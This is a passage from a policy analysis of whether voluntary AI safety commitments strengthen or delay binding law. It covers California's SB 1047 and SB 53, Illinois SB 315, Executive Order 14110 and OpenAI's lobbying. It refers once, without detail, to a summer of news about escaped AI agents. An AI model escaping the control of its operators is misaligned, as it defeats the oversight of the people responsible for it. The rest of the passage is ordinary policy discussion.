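| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration and standards of independence | Registration from 1 January 2029 |

### When developers ask for a law

On 9 September 2026, the day California enacted its two audit laws, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). A developer that already pays for outside evaluation would lose little from a law requiring it, and its less careful rivals would have to pay for it too. OpenAI's request therefore fits the view that voluntary practice creates support for legislation.

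It also fits a more self-interested explanation. A company that operates nationwide would rather follow one federal rule than a growing number of state rules, especially if the federal rule is less strict. The draft bill being negotiated in the Senate that month would have overridden at least some state AI laws. OpenAI had already tried to use voluntary agreements for a similar purpose in August 2025, when it asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI or had signed the EU's Code of Practice. California passed SB 53 the following month and still required developers to publish and follow their own frameworks.

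Some of OpenAI's reasons for preferring federal rules do not depend on its own costs. When it opposed an earlier California bill in 2024, it argued that the federal government was better placed to deal with threats to national security, and that a single national policy would help the United States lead in setting global standards. The first argument has some force because federal agencies have most of the expertise needed to test models for dangerous military and biological knowledge. But a state does not need that expertise to require a company to publish its tests.

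Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was not simply trying to escape state law. Da Costa reports in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* that OpenAI supported SB 315 while industry trade groups opposed it. If so, OpenAI accepted compulsory audits in at least one state. The terms of any federal bill it supports will be better evidence of its aims. A federal law requiring audits at least as strict as those in Illinois would extend that duty nationwide. One that overrode state rules and required only published frameworks could abolish the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

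The Accord commits its signatories to much less than OpenAI asked for. Crowell & Moring note that the Accord's line about possible legislation applies only "over time" and does not support an immediate law. Congress also did not need the Accord as a model, since the Frontier Act already contained many of the same principles.

### How a modest promise can weaken support for a law

The best direct evidence that voluntary action can reduce demand for regulation comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports survey experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. When companies adopted relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes, all three groups became less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

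Most strikingly, even activists and officials were willing to settle for less. One might expect voters to know little about the details of a company's promise, but activists have chosen to work on the subject and officials have some responsibility for policy.

Fairly small changes in support for a law could matter. In the invented example used earlier, a law of strictness 100 had a 40% chance of passing, so the public could expect an average strictness of 40. If developers first adopt checks of strictness 10, the public has 10 for certain, and the law would add another 90. If the chance of the law then falls below one in three, the public can expect weaker checks on average than if developers had done nothing. With voluntary checks of strictness 35, the chance would have to fall below about 8% for that to happen. Weak promises are therefore much more likely to harm the public than strong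 ones.

A promise can also postpone a law without preventing it. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models the interaction between regulators, activists and companies that regulate themselves. In the model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Suppose a law of strictness 100 would otherwise take effect in two years, and companies agree to a strictness of 35 today. The public gains 35 in each of those two years, or 70 in total, but loses 65 for every year that the agreement delays the law. The public therefore has a net gain only if the delay is shorter than about 13 months.

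Whether the experiments apply to AI is uncertain. The effect could be larger for AI, because people have some idea of what a cut in pollution means, but few can judge an AI company's framework, so they might give a vague promise too much credit. It could also be smaller, because the Accord covers only part of the industry and the experiments found the strongest effects when all companies joined. Survey respondents also consider the promise on its own, whereas American voters in 2026 heard about the Accord after a summer of news about escaped AI agents. An announced change in company practice can also increase support for a law instead of reducing it, perhaps by convincing people that there is a problem to solve, and the response differs with people's political views.

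California's SB 53 is a partial counterexample to the view that voluntary agreements delay laws. Legislators argued for the law by citing the voluntary frameworks, which showed that the practice was possible and that some companies were not doing it well enough. Still, the legislature might have passed something stricter without frameworks to copy.

### A revoked order and a vetoed bill

Part of the first White House commitments became compulsory three months after seven companies made them, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected model weights, and the results of their red-teaming.

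The compulsory version ended when Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized the rule for regular reports that it proposed in September 2024. The voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with the US institute outlasted the order. A president can cancel an order in a day, but repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses of Congress. California adopted the order's threshold in SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

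A delay is easier to see in California. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, be able to shut their models down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September, after lobbying by several large developers. SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains none of those three duties. American developers will therefore face their first compulsory audits in Illinois in 2028, instead of in California in 2026.

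This sequence fits the view that voluntary commitments weakened the demand for law, but it does not prove it. Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 adopted key elements of their report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The companies' opposition to SB 1047 may have influenced him more than their promises did. Among the developers that had signed the 2023 commitments, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic concluded that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its drawbacks.

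The level of government may also matter. Developers made their American promises to the White House. Congress has passed no general law on frontier safety, while states that were not party to those promises have passed several. An agreement could reduce the pressure to legislate on the government that signs it while giving other governments wording to copy. However, Congress was badly divided before the agreements and might not have passed a law anyway.

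### Events that would separate the two views

The state laws show that legislators don't always wait for an accident before acting. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and the Illinois legislature approved SB 315 about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. This gives some support to the view that voluntary practice leads to law. But a law passed soon after the next intrusion would be little evidence of the Accord's effect, because the intrusion could explain it.

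A more informative sequence would begin with a quiet period in which the six signatories hired auditors on time and published enough of the results for others to compare methods. If the signatories then supported a federal bill that applied the same requirements to Microsoft, Amazon and smaller rivals, and Congress adopted the methods that had worked, the Accord would have served as a trial run for the law. The companies' support would be most convincing if the bill also included a requirement they had not volunteered for, such as letting a public body choose the auditors.

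The opposite sequence could also begin with the companies meeting the deadlines. Members of Congress who had supported the Frontier Act would then cite this as a reason to remove its audits or its power to suspend development. Developers might still call for a national law, but they would withdraw their support if it left the Illinois audits in place. Records of why legislators changed their votes and which clauses the companies lobbied against would be better evidence than the date a law passed.
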